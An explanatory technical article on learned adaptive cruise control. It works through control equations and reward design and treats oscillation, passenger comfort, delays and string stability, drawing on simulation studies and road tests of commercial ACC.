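# Oscillation, Passenger Comfort and Controllability as Safety Criteria for Learned Adaptive Cruise Control

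## What does adaptive cruise control do, and what changes when it is learned?

Adaptive cruise control (ACC) is a driver-assistance system that adjusts a car's speed, either to hold a speed the driver has chosen or to keep a chosen distance behind the vehicle ahead. The driver still steers. Zhao (2022), in *Adaptive Cruise Controller Design in Vehicular Applications*, traces the idea to the 1970s and the first system to Japan in 1992. That system measured distance with a laser and only warned the driver, who had to brake. Current systems control the engine and brakes automatically.

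In traditional adaptive cruise control, an engineer writes the rule that turns distance and speed into braking or acceleration. A learned controller, usually a neural network, gets its rule from recorded driving or from trial and error in a simulator. Either kind can keep the car clear of the vehicle ahead but still make it repeatedly speed up and slow down, jolt the passengers, or leave the driver unable to correct a mistake in time. Such faults are harder to foresee in a learned controller because nobody wrote its rule.

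### Speed, gap and time gap

The basic terms come from the International Organization for Standardization's ACC standard (ISO, 2010). The set speed is the highest speed the car should reach under ACC. The gap, which ISO calls "clearance", is the distance from the rear of the lead vehicle to the front of the controlled car. The time gap is the gap divided by the controlled car's speed, so a gap of 30 metres at 20 metres per second is a time gap of 1.5 seconds.

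On a clear road, ACC holds the set speed. When the sensors detect a slower vehicle ahead, the system automatically switches to holding a gap behind it, and it switches back when that vehicle speeds up or leaves the lane. The system uses whichever mode gives the lower speed. With a set speed of 120 km/h, the car follows a lead vehicle at 100 km/h, but if the lead vehicle accelerates to 130 km/h, the car goes no faster than 120 km/h. The driver can override the system with either pedal.

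ISO's draft fourth edition of the standard separates systems that work only within a limited speed range from those that can also follow a vehicle to a standstill and move off again when the driver asks. Neither kind has to react to stationary or slow-moving objects, so a car can meet the standard and still depend on its driver to notice a stopped lorry.

### From a request to a movement

The ACC controller does not usually move the throttle or the brakes directly. It requests an acceleration, and a second, lower-level controller works the engine and brakes until the car's measured acceleration matches. Lin, McPhee and Azad (2019), in *Comparison of Deep Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, describe this arrangement for a 2015 Toyota Prius. Write g for the gap, v for the car's own speed, w for the lead vehicle's speed, a for the car's acceleration and u for the requested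 acceleration. The motion then follows three equations:

dg/dt = w − v

dv/dt = a

da/dt = (u − a) / τ

The first two equations are basic kinematics. The gap shrinks when the car is faster than the vehicle ahead, and the car's speed changes at the rate given by its acceleration. The third equation describes the lag between the requested acceleration and the actual acceleration. For the Prius, Lin and colleagues set τ to 0.1 seconds, so after a sudden change in the request, the car completes about 63 percent of the change within 0.1 seconds and 95 percent within 0.3. Earlier road tests on a Prius had also found a dead time of 0.2 seconds before the car begins to respond.

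The controller also needs a target. The usual rule sets the desired gap to a standstill distance d₀ plus a time gap T multiplied by speed:

desired gap = d₀ + T × v

With a standstill distance of 5 metres, a T of 1.5 seconds and a speed of 20 metres per second (72 km/h), the desired gap is 5 + 1.5 × 20 = 35 metres. By ISO's definition, this is a time gap of 35 / 20 = 1.75 seconds, slightly more than T because it includes the standstill distance.

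If the actual gap is 45 metres and the lead vehicle is also travelling at 20 metres per second, the gap error, actual minus desired, is +10 metres. The error changes at the rate (w − v) − T × a, so if the car accelerates at 1 metre per second squared, the error immediately begins to fall at 1.5 metres per second. The actual gap has not yet changed, but the desired gap is growing because the car is gaining speed. To remove the rest of the error, the car has to travel faster than the lead vehicle for a while and then slow to match its speed. If it slows too late, it ends up closer than the desired gap and has to drop back.

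### Controllers that engineers design by hand

A proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller adds the present error, the accumulated past error and the error's rate of change, each multiplied by a number that the engineer tunes. Zhao explains that the accumulated term removes errors that would otherwise persist, but the rate term is sensitive to sensor noise, so engineers often leave it out.

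The intelligent driver model began in 2000 as a description of how people drive in traffic, and engineers have since used it in driver assistance as well. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Twenty-Five Years of the Intelligent Driver Model*, give its formula as

acceleration = A × [1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (desired gap / actual gap)²]

where A is the maximum acceleration, v₀ the desired speed, and δ sets how early the car eases off as it nears that speed. Its desired gap contains an extra term for closing speed, v(v − w) / (2√(Ab)), where b is a comfortable deceleration. With A at 1 and b at 2 metres per second squared, the car in the example would add about 35 metres to its desired gap if it were closing on the lead vehicle at 5 metres per second. It therefore starts braking early.

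Model predictive control uses the motion equations to forecast the next few seconds. It searches for the sequence of requests with the lowest total penalty, which might combine gap error and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). It applies only the first request and repeats the calculation a fraction of a second later.

### Two ways to learn a controller

In imitation learning, engineers train a network on recordings of people driving until, given the recorded gap and speeds, its output matches what the driver did next. They don't need a theory of good following, but the network also learns the drivers' habits, including late braking. *A Knowledge-Informed Deep Learning Paradigm for Generalizable and Stability-Optimized Car-Following Models* (2025) adds that such models can overfit, fitting the quirks of the recordings instead of the general pattern, and that their inner workings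 are hard to analyze theoretically. Some researchers respond with hybrid models that impose physical constraints during training.

Reinforcement learning needs no human example. The controller acts, usually in a simulator, and a formula scores the outcome. Four terms describe the set-up, and the Prius study shows what each can amount to in practice:

- The state is the information on which the controller acts. Lin and colleagues used the gap error, the speed difference and the car's own acceleration.
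- The action is what it can do, here any acceleration request from −3 to +2 metres per second squared.
- The reward is the score at each step, which training tries to make as large as possible in total.
- The policy is the mapping from state to action. Theirs was a network with two layers of 64 units, which comes to roughly 4,500 adjustable numbers. The intelligent driver model has six.

Each training run lasted 20 simulated seconds and started with a random gap error of up to 5 metres either way and a random speed difference of up to 5 metres per second. A second network learned to estimate future reward, and the algorithm shifted the policy towards actions with higher estimates. A million steps, or about 28 hours of simulated driving, took 37 minutes on a desktop computer.

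In this method, the engineer's judgement goes into the reward. Lin and colleagues penalised gap error as a fraction of 15 metres, requested acceleration as a fraction of 3 metres per second squared, and jerk as a fraction of 50 metres per second cubed, all with equal weight, so one metre of gap error receives the same penalty as a jerk of 3.3 metres per second cubed. They write that they chose equal weights "without a specific purpose"; they did not derive them from what passengers tolerate. The comfort mode in *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026) instead subtracts the square of the jerk, so doubling the jerk quadruples its penalty. *Macroscopic Characteristics of Mixed Traffic Flow* (2026) combines a jerk penalty with terms for collision risk, efficiency and speed limits.

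Lin and colleagues gave their learned policy and a model predictive controller the same cost function, which makes the two unusually easy to compare. From 75 initial conditions inside the training range, the learned policy's average cost was 5.8 percent above the best achievable. They then simulated vehicles cutting in and leaving gaps 10 to 20 metres too short, which had not occurred in training, and the policy's excess cost rose to 17.2 percent. The predictive controller stayed at the optimum in both cases because it calculates each control action afresh from the model equations.

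The predictive controller lost its advantage when its equations were wrong. On a detailed model of the Prius, with its delays and power limits, and behind a lead vehicle that followed a standard highway speed profile, the predictive controller's cost was 52.2 percent higher than the learned policy's. The learned policy also needed only 0.7 seconds of computing for one test episode, against about three minutes for the predictive controller. So the learned controller is worse only in some conditions. Its performance depends on how closely the road resembles its training, and there is no formula to inspect for the places where it fails.

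### What is on the road

All of those results come from simulation, as do Zhao's. The clearest case of learning in a cruise control that people can buy is the machine-learning version of Smart Cruise Control that Hyundai (2019) announced, which adapts to the driver's habits. The company gave discomfort as a reason, saying that owners felt "anxious and unstable" when the older system drove differently from them, and that they avoided using it. The new system uses camera and radar data to learn how much distance drivers keep, how briskly they accelerate and how quickly they respond, at different speeds and in different conditions. Hyundai says the system can distinguish more than 10,000 driving patterns and is programmed to avoid learning unsafe ones, but it does not define "unsafe".

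Two of the group's brands now describe the feature in their owner's manuals. Genesis' *Smart Cruise Control settings*, for the 2025 GV70, says the driver can set distance, acceleration and reaction speed by hand or let the car set them based on driving style. This suggests that the learning tunes a fairly conventional controller rather than replacing it, although Hyundai's announcement does not describe the underlying control rule. Kia's *Based on driving style* tells owners that the system learns only while they are driving, and that towing a trailer may reduce control stability.

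Reinforcement learning has also been tested on public roads. Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening*, describe the controllers they prepared for a 100-vehicle test meant to smooth out stop-and-go traffic. The test ran during the morning rush hour on Interstate 24 near Nashville, from 14 to 18 November 2022 (dates from Caltrans' *A Roadmap For Flow Smoothing Via Connected And Automated Vehicles(CAV) In California*). In training, the learning car followed a simulated car that replayed a speed trace recorded on that highway. Simulated human drivers followed the learning car, modelled by the intelligent driver model with random noise added. The team built two kinds of controller, one that requested accelerations and one that worked through the car's existing ACC. *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement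 Learning* (2024) describes a controller for the same highway. Its inputs are observations available from radar and cameras, and telemetry about traffic further down the road.

The newest driver-assistance systems are trained end to end, meaning that neural networks handle everything from perceiving the surroundings to planning a path and controlling the car. Following distance is then one aspect of the network's output, and there may be no separate ACC controller to examine. Nikkei Business' *E2E自動運転サミット2026 イベントリポート* (2026), a sponsored report on an industry summit in Japan, covers Nvidia's version, which uses an in-car model with about two billion parameters. Nvidia runs a conventional driving system alongside the model, and a further layer compares the two proposed paths and selects one. A consultant at the summit said that Level 2++ cars, which largely drive themselves under a driver's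 supervision, were already spreading in China.

Elsewhere, many launches are still to come. Japanese carmakers plan to introduce AI-driven Level 2++ cars from fiscal 2027 (Ziegler, 2026, *Japans Autohersteller wollen ab 2027 selbstfahrende Autos mit Level 2++ in Japan*). Mercedes-Benz has signed a deal to put the British company Wayve's driving software into cars within two years (Lambert, 2026, *Mercedes-Benz signs deal to put Wayve AI Driver in cars*). Hyundai's own system, Atria AI, should follow in the second half of 2029 (Vimal, 2026, *Hyundai eyes 2029 launch for Atria AI driving system*).

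### Three questions beyond distance

All these controllers have to reach a safe distance, but distance alone is a poor measure of how they drive. In the highway test on the detailed Prius model, Lin and colleagues' predictive controller stayed within 0.6 metres of the desired gap, and the learned one within 0.9. But the predictive controller's jerk peaked at 13.7 metres per second cubed, compared with 2.8 for the learned controller. With an added delay of 0.4 seconds, typical of a diesel or petrol lorry, the predictive controller kept oscillating around its target without settling.

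The oscillation criterion concerns whether gap, speed and acceleration settle or keep swinging. Comfort depends on whether the people in the car would accept its accelerations and jerks, and a car can fail this criterion by braking hard once, without oscillating. Controllability, as the term is used in road-vehicle safety rather than control theory, is how likely the driver or others are to avoid harm when the system acts wrongly or stops acting. A very smooth controller can still have poor controllability if it gives the driver no sign of a problem until little time remains.

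## How can a controller reach the target distance and still drive badly?

Two controllers can finish at the same gap after very different rides. Take one simple enough to solve by hand. At every moment it requests

acceleration = k₁ × (gap error) + k₂ × (w − v)

where w − v is the lead vehicle's speed minus the car's own. The number k₁ sets how strongly the car responds to a wrong distance, and k₂ how strongly it responds to a difference in speed. The desired gap is again d₀ + T × v. To keep the algebra short, assume that the car delivers each requested acceleration at once and that the lead vehicle holds a constant speed.

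The car ends up at the lead vehicle's speed, so the final gap is d₀ + T × w. Write e for the deviation from that final gap, e′ for its rate of change and e″ for the rate of change of e′. Then e′ = w − v, the gap error equals e + T × e′, and the car's acceleration equals −e″. Putting these into the control rule gives

e″ + (k₁T + k₂) e′ + k₁ e = 0

The same equation describes a weight on a spring with a shock absorber, where k₁ is the stiffness of the spring and k₁T + k₂ is the strength of the shock absorber. The damping ratio, (k₁T + k₂) / (2√k₁), determines whether the car oscillates. If the car starts at the lead vehicle's speed, it overshoots its target distance when the ratio is below 1 and not otherwise. A desired gap that grows with speed supplies some damping by itself, through the term k₁T.

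### Two controllers, one final gap

In this example, k₁ is 0.25, T is 1.5 seconds, and the car starts 20 metres too far behind the lead vehicle, travelling at the same speed.

With k₂ = 0, the controller responds to gap error alone and the damping ratio is 0.375. The car speeds up and reaches the target gap after 4.2 seconds, but it is still travelling 4.5 metres per second faster than the lead vehicle. At 6.8 seconds it is 5.6 metres too close, which is 28 percent of the initial 20-metre gap error. It then drops back until it is 1.6 metres too far away and keeps oscillating, with each swing 28 percent as large as the one before.

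With k₂ = 0.625, the damping ratio is 1. This speed-matching controller eases off as soon as the car begins to gain on the lead vehicle, and the gap shrinks to its final value without dropping below it. After 30 seconds, both cars are within 10 centimetres of the final gap.

Both controllers also begin with the same jolt. The speeds are equal at the start, so the k₂ term is zero and each controller requests 0.25 × 20 = 5 metres per second squared. That is about half the acceleration of gravity, and two and a half times the maximum that Lin and colleagues allowed their Prius controllers. Removing the oscillation therefore does not make the first second more comfortable for passengers.

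### Measures that tell them apart

Someone who checks only the final distance would pass both controllers. Five other measures describe what happens on the way:

- Overshoot is how far the gap passes its target, in metres or as a share of the starting deviation.
- Settling time is how long the deviation takes to enter a stated band and stay there. The figure means little without the width of the band.
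- Acceleration reversals are the number of times the car changes between speeding up and slowing down. On recorded data, a small threshold keeps sensor noise out of the count.
- Peak jerk is the largest jerk in either direction. It depends on the sampling interval: a sudden jump of 5 metres per second squared reads as 50 metres per second cubed if the samples are 0.1 seconds apart, and as 500 if they are 0.01 seconds apart.
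- Root-mean-square jerk is the square root of the average squared jerk over the run, so brief jolts count for more than they would in a plain average.

For the two controllers, over the first 20 seconds, the equation gives:

| Measure | Distance-only (k₂ = 0) | Speed-matching (k₂ = 0.625) |
|---|---|---|
| Overshoot | 5.6 m | none |
| Settling time, to within 1 m | 15.6 s | 9.5 s |
| Acceleration reversals | 3 | 1 |
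| Hardest braking | 1.9 m/s² | 0.7 m/s² |
| Peak jerk, 0.1 s samples | 50 m/s³ | 50 m/s³ |
| Root-mean-square jerk after the opening jump | 0.81 m/s³ | 0.88 m/s³ |
| Average gap error | 0.0 m | 2.5 m |
| Root-mean-square gap error | 5.2 m | 5.1 m |

The average gap error makes the oscillating controller look better. With k₂ = 0, the acceleration is a quarter of the gap error. The car finishes at the speed it started with, so its accelerations cancel out over the run, and its gap errors must cancel too. Squaring the errors stops them from cancelling, but the controllers still differ by only 2 percent. Root-mean-square jerk also makes the oscillating car look slightly better, because its acceleration changes more slowly after the opening jump, so a low jerk figure is not evidence that a car has stopped oscillating.

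Limiting all acceleration requests to 2 metres per second squared makes the start gentler but barely affects the swing, and the distance-only car still ends up 5.2 metres too close. With the same limit, the speed-matching car does not overshoot and takes only 0.4 seconds longer to settle. Here the car can combine damping, which controls the swing, with an acceleration limit, which softens the start.

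Average jerk is an even worse measure of driving quality than average gap error, because any run that begins and ends at a steady speed has an average jerk of zero. In the results Lin and colleagues report for two controllers on three standard speed profiles, average jerk was 0.0 in all six runs, while the largest jerk ranged from 2.8 to 31.3 metres per second cubed.

### A proof about distance, and the force behind it

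Even a mathematical proof that the car keeps its distance can leave the ride unspecified. Berger and Rauert (2019), in *Funnel cruise control*, designed a controller by hand that needs only the car's speed and its distance to the lead vehicle. It does not need to know the car's mass, its air resistance or the slope of the road. The controller keeps the car inside a "funnel", a band of allowed positions just behind the safety distance. In their simulations the band is 8 metres deep, and the controller aims for the middle. The force on the car is

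force = −k × error, with k = 1 / (1 − (error / 4)²)

where the error is the distance from the middle in metres, positive when the car is too close. As the error approaches 4 metres, k grows without limit, so the car can always brake harder than the situation requires. Berger and Rauert prove that a car that starts inside the allowed region stays inside it for all time, with bounded speed and force.

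These constants also explain the ride. Halfway to the edge of the band, the formula gives a force of less than 3 newtons, too little to have a noticeable effect on a 1,300-kilogram car. Close to the edge, the force is roughly 8 divided by the remaining distance in metres, so it reaches 1,000 newtons when 8 millimetres remain and 10,000 newtons when 0.8 millimetres remain. Braking therefore goes from gentle to emergency in less than a centimetre, a distance far too small for a car's radar to measure.

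In the simulations, the force ranged from minus 10,000 to plus 10,000 newtons, enough to brake or accelerate the car at about 8 metres per second squared. Berger and Rauert acknowledge that the sharp peaks in force are uncomfortable and suggest smoothing them. They also say that the proof assumes the car can produce any force the formula gives. Once the brakes reach their limit, the car may get closer than the safety distance to the car ahead, though it will not necessarily crash.

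*Safe Platooning under Input Constraints with Link-Wise Velocity String Stability* (Trakas, Bechlioulis and Berger, 2026) has since closed much of that gap. It proves that cars with limited braking and engine force avoid collisions under explicit conditions on the vehicles, the settings and the starting state. Limiting the force also limits acceleration, but the force can still jump from one limit to the other, so comfort remains a separate requirement.

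### Rewards that leave out the ride

In reinforcement learning, engineers choose a reward instead of k₁ and k₂. If the reward depends only on distance, two policies that differ only in jerk get the same score.

Such rewards are common. *Analysis and Simulation of Cooperative Buffer Strategies for Traffic Wave Mitigation* (2025), for example, names comfort among the aims of its car-following reward, but the formula has terms only for speed, distance and safe spacing. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025), which covers work in the driving simulator CARLA, finds that collisions, speed and lane position are among the most frequent reward terms, and lists four works with a jerk penalty.

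If the reward doesn't penalize the action itself, the best policy may be the roughest one. *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?* (Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues, 2021) uses optimal control theory to derive the ideal action under different rewards when the action enters the equations of motion linearly, as requested acceleration does here. Without this penalty, the ideal action is generally at one of the limits, full acceleration or full braking. Penalizing the action's absolute size adds zero as a third choice, while penalizing its square generally leads to values in between.

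Seyde and colleagues then tested several learning algorithms on simulated robots. They replaced the usual continuous output with a choice between the two extremes, and on most tasks the restricted versions did about as well. The unrestricted policies had also learned to use mostly extreme actions. Penalising large actions reduced this tendency, but it also made the policies explore less during training, so they sometimes missed better solutions.

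### Squared or absolute penalties

The choice between squared and absolute penalties matters for jerk as well. A car that has to raise its acceleration by 2 metres per second squared can do so in one step of 0.1 seconds, with a jerk of 20 metres per second cubed, or over ten such steps, with a jerk of 2 in each. Summed over the steps, an absolute penalty is 20 either way, while a squared penalty is 400 for the jolt and 40 for the gradual change.

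Squaring the gap error has a drawback near the target, because removing a small remaining error hardly changes the score. Scaled by 15 metres, as in the Prius study, an error of 0.27 metres becomes 0.018, and its square is about 0.0003.

*Steady-State Error Compensation for Reinforcement Learning with Quadratic Rewards* (Wang, Zheng and Lin, 2024) compared squared and absolute penalties on a simulated ACC task. Each run began 5 metres too far back and 5 metres per second slower than a lead vehicle at constant speed, and the reward gave equal weight to gap error, requested acceleration and jerk. With squared penalties, the learned controller settled 0.27 metres from the desired gap. With absolute penalties, it settled 2.9 millimetres from the desired gap, but with large peaks in jerk along the way.

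A numerical optimiser that Wang and colleagues ran on the same squared penalties finished less than a thousandth of a millimetre from the target, so the squared reward did not in itself require the learned controller's 27-centimetre error. The learned controller's total penalty was only 1.3 percent worse than the optimiser's, which shows that a controller can score almost perfectly while keeping the car at the wrong distance persistently.

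Their remedy borrows from the integral term of a PID controller. It keeps the squared penalties and adds another for accumulated gap error. Adding up the error from the very start made training slow, and sometimes it failed to converge, so they tried two alternatives:

- Counting errors only after 12.5 seconds, when the car should have settled, left a final error of 7.3 millimetres.
- Counting all errors, but with a weight that rises during the run, left 9.2 millimetres. This version does not require anyone to know the settling time in advance.

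Wang and colleagues report that jerk fluctuated only slightly in both cases, but they show this in a graph and give no peak or root-mean-square values. Every run used the same starting condition and a lead vehicle at constant speed. Unlike a real PID controller, the network doesn't receive the accumulated error as an input. That error appears in the reward during training, but the inputs are still only gap error, speed difference and acceleration. If a long hill held the car back, a PID controller would increase its output as the error persisted, while this network would have no record that it had persisted.

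### Delays and missing information

A controller trained on a car without delays learns commands suited to an immediate response. On a real car, it keeps commanding acceleration or braking before its earlier commands take effect, and the accumulated effect arrives late. In the worked example, replacing the instant response with a lag of 0.5 seconds cuts the distance-only controller's damping ratio from 0.375 to about 0.25.

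Lin, McPhee and Azad (2019), in *Longitudinal Dynamic versus Kinematic Models for Car-Following Control Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured how delay affects a learned ACC controller. They trained it on a car that responded instantly, then tested it with two kinds of delay. A dead time of 0.2 seconds made the following slightly worse. A lag of 0.5 seconds, typical of a petrol car, did more harm, but the gap error still returned almost to zero. With both delays, the car kept swinging between 0.73 metres too far and 0.22 metres too close.

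Training the controller on the delayed car, with the car's actual acceleration and the commands it had not yet carried out as added inputs, fixed this problem. The new controller came close to the best possible result, but it needed a larger network and 50% more training steps.

The cure works because it gives the controller information it needs to predict the car's next state. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) gives the example of an object on a line, whose next position depends on its speed as well as its current position. *Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays* (2026) explains that with a delay, the next state also depends on earlier commands. Past commands matter for comfort even without a delay. If a controller has neither a record of its last request nor a measurement of the car's acceleration, it cannot predict whether its next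 request will be a small change or a jolt.

Missing information can also make a controller sluggish. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Action* (2025) describes a physical experiment in which a learned controller rotated a cylinder to suppress its vibrations in a flow. The controller settled on slow, cautious movements when its inputs didn't include past commands. After the last two motor commands were added, it reduced the vibration by more than 95 percent.

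Unmodelled delay does not always cause trouble, either. In the Prius study, Lin and colleagues trained their controller without any dead time. When they added 0.4 seconds of it, the learned controller still settled with no remaining error, while the predictive controller oscillated. The Prius model's much shorter lag of 0.1 seconds probably helped, as did a desired gap that grew with speed, which adds damping. The earlier controller that oscillated had to hold a fixed distance in metres, so T was zero.

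### Jumps between nearly identical situations

The gap in the worked example swings slowly, over many seconds, but learned controllers also oscillate much faster. *Addressing Action Oscillations through Learning Policy Inertia* (2021) defines "action oscillation" as choosing different actions in consecutive steps although the state has barely changed. In a car, the controller's request would keep changing from step to step while the gap and speeds stayed almost constant.

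One explanation lies in the critic, the usual name for the second network that estimates future reward. Its estimates guide the policy, so any errors in them carry over. Lee, Kwak and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing the Q-Gradient Field for Policy Smoothness in Actor-Critic Methods*, prove a limit on how fast the best action can change as the state changes:

change in action ≤ (M / μ) × change in state

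The estimates for all possible actions are like a hill with the best action at the top. M is how strongly a small change of state tilts the hill, and μ is how sharply the top curves. A slight tilt hardly moves the highest point if the peak is sharp, but if the top is nearly flat, the same tilt can move it a long way, and the controller jumps to a different action that is almost as good.

The bound holds only where the critic's value estimate curves downwards at its peak. Lee and colleagues found that ordinary critics met this condition in just 14 to 47 percent of the states their policies visited. Reshaping the critic alone produced smoother policies, which supports the explanation. Their experiments used general control tasks and did not include ACC.

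When Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues (2020), in *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning*, trained a drone controller to avoid this flicker, power consumption fell by almost 80 percent. Ahn, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, still describe the flicker as an obstacle to using learned policies on physical robots.

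The total reward does not show whether a controller drives badly either. *DAMPER* (2026) reports reward and an oscillation score separately for several simulated tasks. In a lunar lander task, its smoothing method cut the oscillation score from 1.815 to 0.313 and raised the reward from 205.5 to 266.4. In a hopping robot task, the method cut the oscillation score from 3.061 to 0.240 but also lowered the reward.

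### Coarse steps and unfamiliar starts

Some learning methods can choose only from a short list of actions. If the Prius controller's range of −3 to +2 metres per second squared is divided into five equally spaced values, the options are −3, −1.75, −0.5, 0.75 and 2. Zero is missing, so the car has to alternate between −0.5 and 0.75 to hold a steady speed. If it switches every 0.1 seconds, each switch produces a jerk of 12.5 metres per second cubed. Adding zero to the list would help on a flat road behind a steady vehicle, but not when the car needs an acceleration of 0.3.

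*TreeIRL* (2025), a planner for urban driving, also has five actions, but it avoids these jumps because each action is a value of jerk. The planner adds up the jerk over time to get the acceleration, which therefore changes gradually.

The starting situation matters more for a learned controller than for the two in the worked example. Those two follow a linear equation, so a car that starts twice as far back overshoots by twice as much, and one calculation covers every distance. A neural network's overshoot need not scale this way. In the cut-in tests by Lin and colleagues, the learned controller's excess cost grew as the starting gap moved further from the training range. They compare this to a curve fitted to data, which may be accurate near the data points but drift away elsewhere.

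### A comparison in CARLA

In a University of Bologna study, *A Comparative Analysis of Machine Learning and PID Controllers*, Bravetti, Borriello and colleagues (2025) encountered several of these causes when they built a learned ACC and a hand-designed one in CARLA. The hand-designed version used one PID controller for speed and another for braking, and much of the work went into stopping it from oscillating. Updating the errors at fixed intervals made the throttle and brakes steadier. So did hysteresis, a margin the car has to cross before the system changes mode, which prevents rapid switching.

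The learned version had one network for cruising and one for car-following. The car-following network received two numbers, the safety distance for the car's current speed and the distance to the nearest obstacle, and its reward depended only on the difference between them. Neither number measures the speed of the vehicle ahead. The PID brake controller used time to collision, which depends on the closing speed.

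This limits how well the network can damp its own oscillations. If it responds smoothly to its two inputs, holds the safety distance at every steady speed, and acts on a car without lag, then near the safety distance it must behave like the distance-only controller with k₂ = 0, whose damping ratio is T√k₁ / 2. With a T of 1.5 seconds, a damping ratio of 1 requires a k₁ of about 1.8, and the controller would then request 36 metres per second squared when the car is 20 metres too far back. No car can accelerate that hard, so the network must either overshoot somewhat or respond less than proportionally to large errors.

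The reward, as printed, also penalises small shortfalls in distance more than large ones. The penalty for being too close is 10 divided by the shortfall in metres, so a car loses 20 points for being half a metre too close but only 1 point for being 10 metres too close. Training runs also continued after a collision. If the code matches the formula, a car that had slipped just inside the safety distance could improve its score by driving even closer. Every training run began with the car at the safety distance behind a vehicle that was no faster, so training never started from 20 metres too far back, as the worked example does.

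Bravetti and colleagues conclude that the learned controller outperformed the PID version, particularly in complex scenarios, and that it learned to brake effectively from distance alone. They support this with graphs but report no values for overshoot, settling time or jerk, so their results don't establish which car a passenger would prefer.

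## Does one car's oscillation spread to the cars behind?

In the worked example, both controllers followed a lead vehicle that held a constant speed. In traffic, the lead vehicle speeds up and slows down, and each car's response becomes a disturbance for the car behind it. A line of cars is string stable if a speed disturbance does not grow as it passes from one car to the next. In a string-unstable line, light braking at the front can become hard braking or a full stop further back. The people in the first ACC car may not notice the problem, because the largest speed changes happen behind them.

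A slowdown grows from one car to the next when the following car loses too much distance before it matches the lead vehicle's speed. Suppose the lead vehicle slows by 4.5 metres per second and stays at its new speed. The gap shrinks until the ACC car has slowed by the same amount. Some of that loss is harmless because the desired gap also shrinks, by T × 4.5 metres, or 6.75 metres when the time gap T is 1.5 seconds. If the ACC car loses more than that, it has to drive slower than the lead vehicle for a while to get the extra distance back, so the next car faces a bigger slowdown than the ACC car did. A longer time gap lets the ACC car respond later without this happening.

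### A condition for string stability

The linear controller from the worked example requests an acceleration of k₁ × (gap error) + k₂ × (w − v). Let the lead vehicle's speed rise and fall in a regular wave with frequency ω, which is 2π divided by the period in seconds. For such a wave, taking a rate of change amounts to multiplying by s = iω, where i is the square root of −1. Write W and V for the swings in the lead vehicle's speed and the car's own, and G for the swing in the gap. The equations of motion and the control rule become

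sG = W − V

sV = k₁(G − TV) + k₂(W − V)

Substituting the first into the second gives the ratio of the follower's swing to the leader's:

V / W = (k₂s + k₁) / (s² + (k₁T + k₂)s + k₁)

The denominator contains the same terms that set the damping of a single car. The size of the whole ratio is the amplification, so a value of 1.2 means that the follower's speed swings 20 percent more than the leader's. With s = iω, the size is at most 1 exactly when

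ω² + k₁(k₁T² + 2k₂T − 2) ≥ 0

Fast waves have a large ω² and pass easily. For very slow waves ω² is close to zero, so the controller passes at every frequency only if

k₁T² + 2k₂T ≥ 2

The table applies this to five settings. Overshoot is for a single car that starts at the lead vehicle's speed but too far behind it, as in the worked example.

| k₁ | k₂ | T | Overshoot of one car | k₁T² + 2k₂T | Worst amplification per car | After five cars |
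|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 | 1.5 s | 28% | 0.56 | 1.44 | 6.2 |
| 0.25 | 0.4 | 1.5 s | 2% | 1.76 | 1.007 | 1.03 |
| 0.25 | 0.625 | 1.5 s | none | 2.44 | no growth | no growth |
| 0.25 | 0.625 | 1.1 s | 0.2% | 1.68 | 1.011 | 1.05 |
| 0.05 | 0.4 | 1.0 s | none | 0.85 | 1.07 | 1.4 |

The distance-only controller in the first row amplifies every wave with a period longer than about 10.5 seconds. Amplification is greatest at a period of about 15 seconds, where a wave triples in size after three cars. This growth cannot continue for long in real traffic, because the cars reach their acceleration limits or stop.

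With k₂ at 0.4, a car that starts 20 metres too far back overshoots by only 42 centimetres, which its passengers would hardly notice. The condition still fails, but by so little that a wave takes about 105 cars to double. In the last row, each car settles without overshooting, yet a wave with a period of about 47 seconds doubles in ten cars. A smooth approach by one car therefore does not show that a line of such cars is stable.

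The third and fourth rows describe the same controller with two gap settings. It is string-stable as long as T is at least 1.27 seconds, so a driver can make the car string-unstable just by selecting a shorter gap.

### Commercial ACC on the road

Li, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Car-following behavior characteristics of adaptive cruise control vehicles based on empirical experiments*, tested an ordinary mid-size electric car identified only as Model X. Two of these cars, both under ACC, followed a human-driven car on a highway and a rural road. The lead driver held 35, 45 or 65 mph (56, 72 or 105 km/h), slowed by 5 or 10 mph, and then returned to the original speed, either at once or after 10 to 15 seconds. The team also varied the braking (mild or strong) and used two of the car's seven gap settings, which made 48 combinations, and drove each one twice. They left out the longest gap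 setting because other drivers kept cutting in.

A single ACC car sometimes amplified the disturbance and sometimes damped it, depending on the gap setting, the speed and how the lead vehicle moved. Afterwards, its speed could overshoot or undershoot before settling. In the line of three, the disturbance grew from one ACC car to the next. Li and colleagues infer that cars further back in a long line would have to brake very hard and then accelerate hard. They extrapolate from two ACC cars of one model on one dry day, but tests with longer lines also suggest this.

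Li and colleagues summarise several of these:

- Gunter and colleagues tested seven car models from two makers and found all seven string unstable. In one run with seven identical cars, each car braked harder than the one in front.
- Makridis and colleagues drove five different models in a line. The line was unstable in every disturbance they tried.
- Knoop and colleagues took seven ACC cars from four makers on a 500-kilometre trip on public roads. Lines longer than three or four cars became unstable, with a risk of collision, although surrounding drivers often broke up the line by changing lanes.

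Response times help to explain these results. Makridis and colleagues estimated that their five cars took 1.7 to 2.5 seconds to respond, and Li and colleagues found that Model X's response time was much longer than the time gap in its controller. If a car responds 2 seconds late and then brakes exactly as the lead vehicle did, it loses 9 metres of gap when the lead vehicle slows by 4.5 metres per second. With a T of 1.1 seconds, its desired gap shrinks by only about 5 metres. The car has to drive slower than the lead vehicle to recover the other 4 metres, or brake harder to avoid losing them. Either way, the car behind gets a stronger disturbance.

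Studies of everyday driving are more favourable to ACC because they look at one car at a time. In a study of eight drivers and four ACC models, also in Li and colleagues' survey, Schakel and colleagues found that acceleration varied less with ACC on than off. Both findings can be true of the same car, since ACC may smooth out a human driver's small corrections and still respond too late to a real slowdown.

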